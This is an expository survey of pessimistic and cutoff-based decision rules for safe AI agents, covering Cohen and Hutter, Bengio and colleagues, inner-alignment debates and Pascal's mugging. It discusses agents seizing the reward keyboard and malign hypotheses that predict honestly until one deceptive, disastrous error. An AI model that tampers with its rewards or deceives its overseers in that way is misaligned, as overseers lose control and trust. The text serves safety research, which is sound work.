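Cohen and Hutter suggest, in an informal argument, that the same mechanism could stop an agent from tampering with its own rewards. They imagine operators who enter the rewards on a keyboard. In one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. Both models give the same rewards as long as nobody interferes with the keyboard. An agent that averages over the models may want to seize the keyboard to find out which is right, while a pessimistic agent that admits both gives this plan the low score it has under the second model.

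Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of theories, one about whether harm has occurred and the other about whether anyone has recorded it. The ratio between their credences stays fixed until the recording fails, so the true theory doesn't become more credible relative to the other before then. A low enough cutoff α is likely to keep both theories in the set, and an agent that considers both can avoid the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

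### Keeping only the truth in the set

Bengio and colleagues need only keep the true theory in the set. In their set-up, that theory gives the true probability of harm, so while it is in the set, the highest admitted estimate of harm can't be below the true probability. They prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting credence, then with probability at least 1 − δ the relative cutoff admits it at every step. By the share-price argument, the probability that its credence ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, its credence stays above α, and so does its share of the running total, because that total never exceeds 1.

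With a starting credence of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, any α below 0.0005 is enough. Keeping the 20-bit alarm would require an α about a million times smaller. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs the alarm because its true model predicts only the rewards it will receive, and those may stay high after a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is a harm under the true hypothesis, Bengio and colleagues' condition is enough. In the running example, if H3 is true, α must be below about 0.00005.

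Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner also needs only the true hypothesis, the correct model of the person it imitates, to stay in the admitted set. The probability that this model ever leaves the set is at most α/w. In their restaurant example, if the half a million models start with equal credence, this bound is about one in 190 million. While the true model is in the set, the program is never more likely to take an action on its own than the employee is to take it.

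The example ran 20 times, for 32,768 steps each time. A simulated client quits if the recommendations made so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. No client quit in any run, and the program asked the employee for help about 487 times per run. Clients want a recommendation in only three steps out of eight, and the program asked for help in about 4 per cent of those steps.

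The proved limit on asking is much weaker than this result. If the program's probability of asking at each step is cubed and the cubes are added up, the expected total is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. In the restaurant example, this comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the total for a run of 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and do not know whether it can be improved.

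They also prove that a disaster that is extremely unlikely when the employee acts remains unlikely when the program acts, as long as the true model stays in the set. But the bound on the disaster's probability under the program falls only as the cube of a logarithm grows. Making the employee a million times less likely to cause the disaster adds only about 14 to that logarithm.

### The exploding bandit

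Bengio and colleagues tested their bound in a small simulation based on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. There are ten arms, each with some of ten possible features, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible lists and updates after each reward. The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds roughly what can be expected from the best arm, so the agent's goal conflicts with avoiding harm, as profits can conflict with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

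Before each step, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared four ways to estimate this probability.

| Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| The true probability, which a real agent would not know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| The average over all hypotheses, weighted by credence | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true probability |
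| The highest probability on any hypothesis admitted by the relative cutoff | Depends strongly on α |
| The probability on the hypothesis with the highest product of credence and harm | About as cautious as the relative cutoff with a low α |

Many deaths occurred with the true probability because small risks add up. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of surviving 25 actions is only about 7 per cent.

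With α close to 1, the relative cutoff rarely blocked an arm and the agent often died. Taking more risks increased its reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 it died so early in many episodes that its reward began to fall. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

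The theorem gives an informative bound only when α is set cautiously, below about 0.001, because the true list starts with a credence of 1/1,024. At such an α, the agent begins with all 1,024 lists in the admitted set, including the one on which every feature adds to the reward. If that list were true, an arm with five features would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The guardrail therefore blocks most arms before the agent has learned anything. If it blocks them all, the agent never gets the evidence that would show some of them to be safe.

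Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the highest admitted estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. At larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of the overestimates were for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

All the hypotheses in this experiment start out equally credible, so it does not test whether a cutoff can protect against a rare grave harm. It shows how much is lost to caution at the settings where the theorem applies. Bengio and colleagues list this loss as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

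### Whether such a cautious agent is useful

Michael Cohen introduced Cohen and Hutter's agent on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He wrote that he did not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident it was safe. He expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting and to be less likely to outperform people.

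Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could still be useful. They suggest, hesitantly, that people very often fail to notice patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. An agent with β = 0.99 could use those patterns. But the 20-bit alarm needs a β of 0.9999999995, and people probably miss far fewer patterns that are that certain, so the argument does not show that a safe agent would be useful.

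Cohen also thinks that a much lower β would stop the agent from seizing the keyboard in Oxford. This seems right, because the model in which the operators' satisfaction matters is fairly credible. A designer can therefore make an agent both safe and useful when a credible hypothesis implies the harm. The difficult cases are harms like H3, which only an improbable hypothesis implies.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that an agent with a high enough β might end up always deferring to the mentor, which would make it useless. The theorem about asking partly addresses this, since the probability of asking falls towards 0 at any β below 1. But Cohen and Hutter don't show how fast it falls, so the agent could defer for a billion steps before asking becomes rare. They explain that a general guarantee of low losses is impossible in environments with traps, where one mistake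 can be permanent.

Shah's summary also says that the agent asks only finitely many times, but the paper proves only that the probability of asking falls towards 0. If that probability were 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, the expected number of questions would still be infinite.

### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* led to a long argument about hypotheses that are goal-seeking programs. Such a program might predict perfectly to gain credence, then make one false prediction when an error would be disastrous. Michael Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) presents the imitation learner as a solution. As long as the true model is in the admitted set, a malign program can only cause a disagreement, which makes the learner ask the demonstrator instead of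 acting.

In what *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls the consensus algorithm, an agent makes a prediction only when its leading hypotheses agree. These might be its top 100, or all those with a credence above 0.01 per cent. If at least one of them is harmless and always as accurate as the rest, the malign ones can only agree with it or block the prediction.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that we could ask as many questions as would be needed. In the discussion of the post, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a procedure in which the number of questions depends on the ratio between the total credence of the malign hypotheses and the credence of the true one. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argues that if hypotheses are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the intended one took 100 bits more to describe than an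 effective malign one. In the worst case, each question eliminates only one malign hypothesis with the same credence as the true one. At a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, a learner that asked a billion questions a second would then need about 40 trillion years.

michaelcohen replies that a malign program has to work out the truth and also decide when to deceive, so the honest part of it should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answers that part of a program is not always simpler than the program itself, because a short program can generate a much longer one and run it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* takes a similar view. If the world contains agents with goals, even an honest hypothesis has to describe goals and planning, and a malign one can reuse that description at little extra cost.

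Cohen's other reply is that one question is enough to expose a malign program, however much credence it has, along with any others that err at the same moment. He sees no reason for one of them to err at a less useful moment so that the others can succeed later. Christiano objects that if a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding useless bits to it would produce about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are still shorter than the true one. He also thinks a competent program would avoid erring at a moment when so many others were going to err that the learner was sure to ask.

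Neither of them proves his case. They disagree mainly about the number of questions, because a low enough α keeps the true model in the set either way. But the designer has to choose α without knowing the ratio. If she sets it for a ratio of 2²⁰ and the real ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, she also loses the guarantee that the true model stays in the set.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that training a neural network usually produces a single model, without a list of the next-best ones. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and comparing their predictions. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If so, they may all miss the same danger, and their agreement would be weak evidence of safety.

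### When the true values are missing

All these bounds assume that the true hypothesis starts with nonzero credence. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski asks why we should expect this of human values. There may be no single function that captures what we want, and if there is one, the agent may be unable to represent it. Demski warns that in either case the agent's credences might never converge. He is discussing averages, but the objection applies to cutoffs too. If w is 0, the formulas guarantee nothing, and no choice of β or α can admit the true hypothesis.

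Evidence does not necessarily make up for this. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, credence can still concentrate on the theories that best predict the data. But a theory can predict data very well and still be wrong about which outcomes are harmful. *AISC team report*, written by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, adds that the best-scoring actions are usually far from those designers have much data on. The agent therefore relies heavily on its starting credences when choosing them, and these are notoriously hard to specify.

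A commenter on Demski's essay replies that designers can define human values as the result of a process and make the set of possible results so large that they are confident it leaves nothing out. The correct values are then in the set by definition. Demski is attracted to methods that do not need such a large set, partly because he doubts that people have exact utility functions.

A larger set of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one. But as with Kosoy's floor, it also needs a looser cutoff, because the true hypothesis usually starts with less credence. To be sure of keeping it, the designer has to admit less credible hypotheses.

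An agent can avoid a catastrophe even when the true account of value is missing from its hypotheses, because a false hypothesis may rate the same action as catastrophic. Suppose the true account is not among H1 to H4, and on that account Bold is catastrophic for a reason nobody has thought of. If H3 is in the admitted set, the agent still avoids Bold, though for the wrong reason. No theorem guarantees that this will happen, but it becomes more likely as the agent admits more hypotheses on which some action is catastrophic.

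## How one admitted hypothesis takes over the choice

Admitting more hypotheses protects the agent from more harms, but also makes it more likely that a single far-fetched hypothesis will determine the choice. How this happens depends on whether the agent averages across hypotheses or looks at the worst case, and a remedy for one kind of takeover may not prevent the other.

### Large stakes and mere admission

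When the agent averages, H4 lowers Modest's score by the credence in H4 multiplied by the loss. Modest would average 5.9 without H4. At a credence of one in a million, H4 makes the agent reject Modest only if the loss is above 5.9 million, which is large enough to outweigh H4's improbability.

Under the worst-case rule, credence stops mattering once H4 is in the admitted set, and the size of the loss hardly matters either. Any loss puts Modest's worst score below 0, which is what Nothing always scores. The table varies the loss while keeping all four hypotheses in the set.

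| Loss from Modest on H4 | Average for Modest | Choice by averaging | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | Modest | Nothing |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | Modest | Nothing |
| 100,000,000 | −94.1 | Nothing | Nothing |

In the top row, the worst-case agent gives up a plan worth at least 5 points on every other hypothesis to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 point. It would still do nothing if Modest scored a trillion on H1 instead of 6. If Modest scored 200 on H1, an averaging agent would choose it, because its average would be about 80 even with the full loss on H4.

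Unlike averaging, the worst-case rule resists far-fetched promises. Adding a hypothesis to the set can lower an action's worst score but never raise it. A one-in-a-million hypothesis under which Bold alone gains a billion points would add 1,000 points to Bold's average and make an averaging agent choose Bold, while a worst-case agent would ignore the billion.

### The jump at the cutoff

Suppose the floor is exactly 0.000001 and the agent's credence in H4 is 0.000000999, just below it. The agent considers only H1, H2 and H3 and chooses Modest. If one billionth of the agent's total credence moves from H1 to H4, H4 enters the set, the worst score for Modest drops from 5 to −100,000,000, and the agent chooses Nothing. The same shift lowers Modest's average score by only 0.1. The choice changes at the same point under a mass cutoff of 0.999999 or a relative cutoff of 0.000001.

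H4 thus goes from having no influence on the choice to being able to rule out Modest, and a credence of 0.4 would give it no more influence. An observation that is 0.2 per cent more probable on H4 than on the other hypotheses is enough to raise H4's credence above the cutoff, and the next observation may lower it below the cutoff again. An agent that recomputes its admitted set at every step, as Cohen and Hutter's does, could start the plan, stop and start again on evidence too weak for a person to notice.

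Credences this small are also mostly guesses. Hardly anyone could say whether a strange theory of value deserves one chance in a million or one in two million. When the agent averages, doubling a hypothesis's credence doubles its influence. Under the worst-case rule, the same error usually makes no difference, but near the cutoff it can determine whether the hypothesis is excluded or controls the choice.

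### Pascal's mugging

The standard example of large stakes taking over a choice is a finite version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger claims that our world is a simulation and demands five dollars. If refused, he says, he will use magic powers from outside the simulation to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for huge numbers, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

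The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the probability that the threat is real is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. An agent that averages over hypotheses and gives the threat even this much credence will pay.

Nick Bostrom (2009), in a dialogue also called *Pascal's Mugging*, uses smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to return ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the money, so he refuses. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal refuses again because he finds the larger promise much less credible. The mugger then claims he can grant any amount of happy life, and asks how likely it is that this is true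 and that he will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal answers 1 in 10 quadrillion.

Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and he values two thousand happy days exactly twice as much as one thousand, without limit. Once the mugger knows how likely Pascal thinks he is to deliver a prize, he only has to name a large enough one. Pascal puts the probability at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of that offer is 100 happy days, which leaves Pascal with an expected gain of 99, and he hands over the wallet.

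A worst-case agent would keep its wallet here, because at worst it loses the wallet by paying and loses nothing by refusing. It is far more vulnerable to the threat in Yudkowsky's version, and the mugger doesn't need an astronomical number to exploit it. If he demands five dollars and threatens six dollars' worth of damage, the agent pays as long as the threat is credible enough to pass the cutoff. A mugger who understands the worst-case rule should therefore threaten something small and easy to believe.

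One reader replied to Yudkowsky that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people do what they say more often than chance would predict. That is enough to make an averaging agent pay, because at these stakes the slightest difference in probability outweighs everything else. Under the worst-case rule, the difference doesn't matter as long as both possibilities are in the admitted set. Paying and refusing then have equally terrible worst results, apart from the five dollars, so the agent keeps its money. But if the cutoff falls between the two credences, only the threat is admitted, and the agent pays.

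### Why simplicity does not help

A sensible starting credence may not be low enough. Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction, covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and halves a hypothesis's starting credence for each extra bit in its program. The mugger's story needs a complicated program, so it starts with a tiny credence. But as Yudkowsky explains, a short program can name an enormous number. Suppose each extra arrow adds ten bits to the description, and the credence with one arrow is c.

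| Stake | Size | Credence | Credence × stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 | 27 | c | 27c |
| 3↑↑3 | About 7.6 trillion | c / 1,024 | About 7.4 billion × c |
| 3↑↑↑3 | A tower of 7.6 trillion threes | c / 1,048,576 | Still about the whole tower × c |

Yudkowsky considers a further penalty for hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. He calls this a hack that would solve the problem, but doubts that it is true. The penalty might also lead us to believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory than real galaxies.

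He had discussed a variant of the problem with the mathematician Peter de Blanc in 2006. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves a general version. In it, the agent gives some credence to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, and each credence is at least some positive amount that a program can calculate from the hypothesis's description. If the agent's scores are computable and lack an upper limit, a lower limit, or both, the average score of any untried action is undefined.

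The proof lists all programs in order and defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs on a given input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a new record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with all the data so far and whose stake is at least that record. One divided by the hypothesis's credence stays below a computable function, so infinitely often the stake is larger than one divided by the credence. In each of those cases the stake times the credence is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

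In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and scores its whole history of observations. He acknowledges that scoring observations is questionable, like assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family rather than about her family. Each hypothesis in this proof gives the agent the same sequence of observations whatever it does. If scores have no lower limit, then for any number, some admitted hypothesis gives every plan a score below it, so a worst-case agent without a cutoff cannot rank its plans either.

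All three cutoffs leave a finite set, so the averages and the worst scores exist again. De Blanc lists this among the possible solutions, suggesting that perhaps the agent should not consider every computable environment. But a finite set can still contain one hypothesis that outweighs the rest.

### Lower credence for larger promises

Pascal was safe while he trusted the mugger less as the offers grew. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that his mistake was to give a single probability for every promise before hearing any of them. It distinguishes three cases. If credence falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can always win by promising more. If the two change at the same rate, a promise ten times larger is ten times less credible, so its expected value doesn't rise. If credence falls faster, larger promises have lower expected value.

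The essay favors the middle case because the last one depends on how the mugger divides his offer. An agent might turn down one request for $20 but accept 2,000 requests for a penny, each with a smaller and more believable promise, although the total is the same.

The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason for such a penalty in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. Few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, so the chance of being in that position should be about 1 in 20 quadrillion. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that this penalty would also make us absurdly pessimistic about ordinary large effects. If trillions of people will live in the coming millennia, we would have to start from odds of one in trillions that anyone alive now can do anything about global warming.

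For a worst-case agent, the penalty works only by pushing large threats below the cutoff. With a cutoff of one in a million and a credence of 1/X for a threat of size X, the agent ignores every threat larger than a million. Smaller threats remain in the set, and the agent gives in to them whenever the mugger asks for less than he threatens to destroy.

Pascal could instead distrust his own estimates. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend points out that the difference between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ turns a good deal into a bad one, and that nobody can judge such probabilities reliably. Suppose half of all muggers are honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and half with probability 10⁻²⁰, and that Pascal's guesses about which sort he has met are worthless. Whatever he guesses, the real probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, a mugger who offers him a 50 per cent expected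 profit on that estimate promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. At the real probability, that promise is worth only about 0.75 of a day, so Pascal should plan to refuse.

If he guesses the lower figure, the same mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which are actually worth more than 7,500. Pascal should then plan to accept, so he ends up trusting the muggers who look least trustworthy. Allowing for mistakes changes how large an offer must be, but Russell finds that some offers are still large enough to win. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, and the next section discusses their argument.

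### Limiting the stakes

De Blanc thinks the simplest remedy may be a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. If no score in the running example could go below −1,000, H4 would lower Modest's average by only a thousandth of a point. But the limit would also remove most of H3's effect, and the agent would choose Bold. Averaging selects Modest only if the limit is between about 3,900 and 5.9 million, so the designer still has to find a number that keeps enough of H3's effect without letting H4 decide the choice. This number applies to the size of the loss rather than its probability, which raises the question of how to compare losses between hypotheses at all.

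*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent whose pleasure is capped at 20 billion units would one day reach the cap and then have no reason to do anything. If the agent's score instead approached its maximum without ever reaching it, the agent would still have reasons to act, though they would become very weak.

Limiting how low a score can go does not help a worst-case agent. With the limit at −1,000, H4 still gives Modest its lowest score, so the agent still does nothing. Cohen and Hutter's alarms work even though their rewards can't fall below 0. Only removing the hypothesis or showing that it is false ends its influence.

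A probability floor does stop Bostrom's mugger. With a floor of one in a trillion, Pascal ignores a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion, whatever the prize. But anyone who knows where the floor is can exploit it by offering bets whose risks it ignores. In another example from *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a man treats every probability of 1/20 or less as zero. His friend rolls a twenty-sided die and pays him a penny unless it lands on 20, in which case he owes her more than he has. He concludes that he can't lose. If they play twenty times, his chance of ruin is about 64 per cent.

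### Armstrong's case against the minimum

These examples suggest that averaging has trouble with hypotheses that involve enormous stakes, while the worst-case rule has trouble with every hypothesis it admits. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks the second problem is worse. His *Bayesianism versus Conservatism versus Goodhart* describes an agent that knows which features of the world might matter but not which ones do. He sorts these features into three classes.

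- Valuable variables add to the total roughly in proportion to their size.
- Necessary variables must stay positive or everything else loses its value. The existence of conscious minds might be one.
- Disastrous variables, such as suffering, do increasing damage as they become more negative.

The agent has a list of candidates for each class and knows how many of them are genuine. Each way of choosing the genuine ones is a value hypothesis, with the score

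(sum of the valuable variables) × (1 if all the necessary ones are positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of e⁻ᵛ over the disastrous ones),

where v is the level of a disastrous variable. One agent averages this score over all the hypotheses, which are equally likely, and the other uses the lowest score.

The averaging agent and the minimizer treat the disastrous variables in a similar way. If one candidate in a million is genuine, the averaging agent multiplies the penalty by a millionth. Because the penalty is exponential, this reduced penalty matches the minimizer's once the variable has fallen only about 14 units further. A steep loss can therefore protect against an unlikely harm without any cutoff.

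The averaging agent and the minimizer treat necessary variables differently. Armstrong imagines 10²⁴ candidate variables, only one of which is actually necessary. The averaging agent expects to lose 1/10²⁴ of the value if it lets one candidate fail, so it accepts that loss for a reasonable gain. The minimizer protects every candidate as if it were the necessary one.

Once one candidate has failed, the minimizer behaves even worse. Suppose the valuable variables add up to a million, and it could reduce them to 1 in return for a one-in-a-billion chance of restoring the failed candidate. If it declines, its worst score is 0, because under one hypothesis nothing else counts without that candidate. If it accepts, its worst score is a billionth. It therefore accepts, and it would do so however large the total it had to give up.

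A credibility cutoff cannot solve the problem in this case, because all the hypotheses are equally credible. As with the million equal hypotheses earlier, a practical cutoff admits either none of them or a subset that depends on an arbitrary ordering. The averaging agent needs no ordering, because it can give each hypothesis a very small weight.

### Whether a better average can replace the minimum

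Armstrong draws a general conclusion from this comparison. His argument has four steps.

1. Anyone who prefers the minimum must have a reason, namely that there are circumstances in which the average does badly and the minimum does better.
2. If she can describe those circumstances, she can estimate how bad they are and what she would give up to avoid them.
3. She can build that estimate into the average, for instance as a steeper loss.
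4. The improved average gives the protection she wanted and can also weigh it against other benefits, which the minimum cannot.

A good average should then do at least as well as the minimum. Armstrong says he has not fully proved this but thinks there is a strong case that the average is safer. The running example fits his view, since averaging selects Modest when the loss is above 3,900 on H3 and below 5.9 million on H4, just as the worst-case rule does with a well-placed cutoff. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which has one very large possible loss, does something similar.

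The second step seems the weakest. A designer may prefer the minimum precisely because she does not trust her estimates. Armstrong himself considers that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, which would make the crude rule safer in practice. He would like the AI system to allow for that tendency, but concedes that this may be too clever as well. The methods also differ in how much accuracy they need. Armstrong notes that a wrong count of the genuine variables only rescales part of the average, whereas putting a variable in the wrong class can be ruinous. With a cutoff, a slightly wrong credence can be ruinous too, as the jump shows.

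A reader of the post describes a case where using the minimum looks right. An enemy has a limited number of landmines and has placed them where our vehicle is most likely to hit one. If we can't predict the enemy by any other means, we have to assume the worst arrangement, because the enemy chose it to be the worst for us. Strictly, the solution is to choose the route at random, using the probabilities that do best against the worst arrangement, so averaging still plays a part. But the example shows that the right credences can depend on somebody's wish to harm us.

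Pascal's mugger also works against the agent, by inventing hypotheses. Focusing on the worst case is a good defence against an enemy who chooses where the danger is, but it works poorly against the mugger, who chooses what the agent worries about.

### Demski's case against the average

The dispute began when Armstrong claimed that an agent with well-described uncertainty about its goals could escape Goodhart's law. Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He fears that averaging can sacrifice the true values, and a small example shows how.

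Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1, and the agent gives the true hypothesis a credence of 0.4 and divides the rest among three wrong ones. If an action lowers the true score from 1 to 0 and raises the three wrong scores from 0 to 1, the credence-weighted average rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the agent takes the action. The same can happen whenever the true hypothesis has a credence below one half.

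Demski thinks things would usually go better than this, because the plausible hypotheses are all attempts to explain the same evidence and should agree about familiar situations. But they may disagree about unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar plans far outnumber familiar ones, and the agent is looking for the highest average value, so it may well find a strange plan that is extremely good under most hypotheses and terrible under one. Uncertainty also doesn't necessarily produce a compromise. In Demski's example, an agent with equal credence in making paperclips and making staples may fill the universe with whichever is more efficient.

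Armstrong replied that steep losses would protect the true values even if the agent gave them a low credence. He expects the best account of our values to resemble a smoothed minimum over the things we care about, so that plenty of one cannot make up for the lack of another. The caution is then built into each hypothesis, and the agent can safely average them.

This answers Demski only if the designer knows that the losses are steep, which Demski was unwilling to assume. Steep losses also bring back the mugging problem. With the exponential penalty above, a disastrous variable with a credence of 10⁻²⁴ lowers the average by about 0.005 points when its level is −50, but by about 114 points when its level is −60, which is many times Bold's largest gain.

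Another commenter expected the agent to ask its overseer whenever a plan scored very badly under a plausible hypothesis. Demski agreed that it would ask for a while, but there would be a limit to what it would give up for an answer. Eventually, the available evidence may be unable to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, and the agent will then accept a bad outcome under one of them in exchange for a large enough gain under the others. The commenter also suggested banning any plan with at least a 5 per cent chance of falling below some minimum score, and admitted that both numbers were arbitrary. In the running example, that rule would permit Bold, whose chance of catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent.

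*AISC team report* helps explain why both men can be partly right. It compares an action's measured score with its expected true value. In one calculation, the measurement errors vary widely in size, and an extremely high score is usually a sign of a large error. An agent with the correct probabilities knows this and prefers actions with moderate scores, so averaging works as Armstrong hopes. But an agent that has only estimated probabilities maximizes a proxy for the correct average, and the original problem recurs one level up. The team doubts that adding probabilities about those probabilities would help.

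Demski's argument gives a designer who can't supply good estimates a reason to protect some hypotheses more than their credence warrants, but no way to choose which ones. He mentions one alternative to averaging: raise each hypothesis's score to the power of its credence and multiply the results. If any hypothesis gives an outcome a score of 0, the product is 0, so the agent never completely sacrifices one hypothesis for the sake of the others.

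Demski suspects that this proposal has problems of its own. One is that an improbable hypothesis can still decide the choice. If a hypothesis has a credence of one in a million, a score of 0.001 under it lowers the product by less than a thousandth of one per cent, but a score of exactly 0 makes the whole product 0, whatever the other scores are. An agent that multiplied its scores would therefore need a credibility cutoff as well.

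## The step-by-step argument against any fixed cutoff

An agent with a credibility cutoff treats two almost equally credible hypotheses very differently if one falls just above the line and the other just below it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that moving the line can't solve this problem. Anyone who ranks her options consistently and refuses to let remote possibilities dominate her decisions must somewhere treat two risks very differently even though their probabilities hardly differ.

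### A series of good trades

In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only 0.1 per cent less likely, so refusing seems timid. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

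Barrett (2024), in *In Defense of Moderation*, uses a steeper version in which each trade cuts the probability by 1 per cent.

| Trades | Probability | Years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.9801 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1,375 | 0.000000996 | 10¹³⁷⁵ |

After 1,375 trades, the probability has fallen from certainty to just under one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking such prospects has at least one of three properties.

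- **Reckless:** for any payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the original payoff for certain.
- **Timid:** at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability, and this remains true however strictly we define "slight".
- **Non-transitive:** for some A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

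If a ranking is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff (perhaps more than tenfold) makes up for each slight cut in probability. A finite number of slight cuts leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If the ranking is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the ranking is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical.

Someone might refuse one of the trades. Beckstead and Thomas reply by dividing a trade into changes that are even harder to refuse. Suppose a timid person has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and would not exchange it for a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives. We first offer her a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives and a further 0.1 per cent chance of saving 999, so her total chance of saving lives stays at 10 per cent. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998.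 After 1,000 such changes, she has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody, which is a trade she said she would refuse. She must therefore reject at least one change that saves ten times as many lives in the likely case and one fewer in the unlikely case.

### Where a cutoff breaks the chain

The same reasoning applies to harms. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism to cover both good and bad outcomes, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

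The argument uses a series of cases. In case n, an action loses 10ⁿ points if a certain grave-harm hypothesis is true and gains 10 points otherwise. Doing nothing scores 0, and the agent's credence in the hypothesis is 0.99ⁿ. From one case to the next, the catastrophe becomes 1 per cent less likely and ten times worse. An agent that refuses to act in one case therefore seems to have even more reason to refuse in the next, and an agent that averages over both hypotheses refuses in every case.

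An agent with a cutoff refuses for a while and then acts. With only two hypotheses, all three kinds of cutoff work alike. Once the grave-harm hypothesis is the less credible one, it is admitted if its credence is at least t for a floor, 1 − β for a mass cutoff, or α for a relative cutoff.

| Value of t, 1 − β or α | Last case in which the agent refuses | First case in which it acts |
|---|---|---|
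| 0.01 | 458 | 459 |
| 0.0001 | 916 | 917 |
| 0.000001 | 1,374 | 1,375 |
| 0.0000001 | 1,603 | 1,604 |

With a cutoff of 0.0001, the agent refuses in case 916, where its credence in the catastrophe is about 0.0001004. In case 917, its credence is about 0.0000994 and the loss is ten times greater, but the agent acts to gain 10 points. It would still act if the loss were a trillion times greater still. A stricter or looser cutoff only moves this switch to another case. Smaller steps make the chain longer and the two cases on either side of the cutoff even more alike.

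Beckstead and Thomas find this pattern in the most defensible form of small-probability discounting they can construct. Anyone who discounts this way must rank a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives no higher than a chance of creating one life, if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. For harms, they must prefer a risk of an enormous loss to a risk of a small one, given the same probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas consider this untenable, and they think timidity is harder to defend for harms than for gains.

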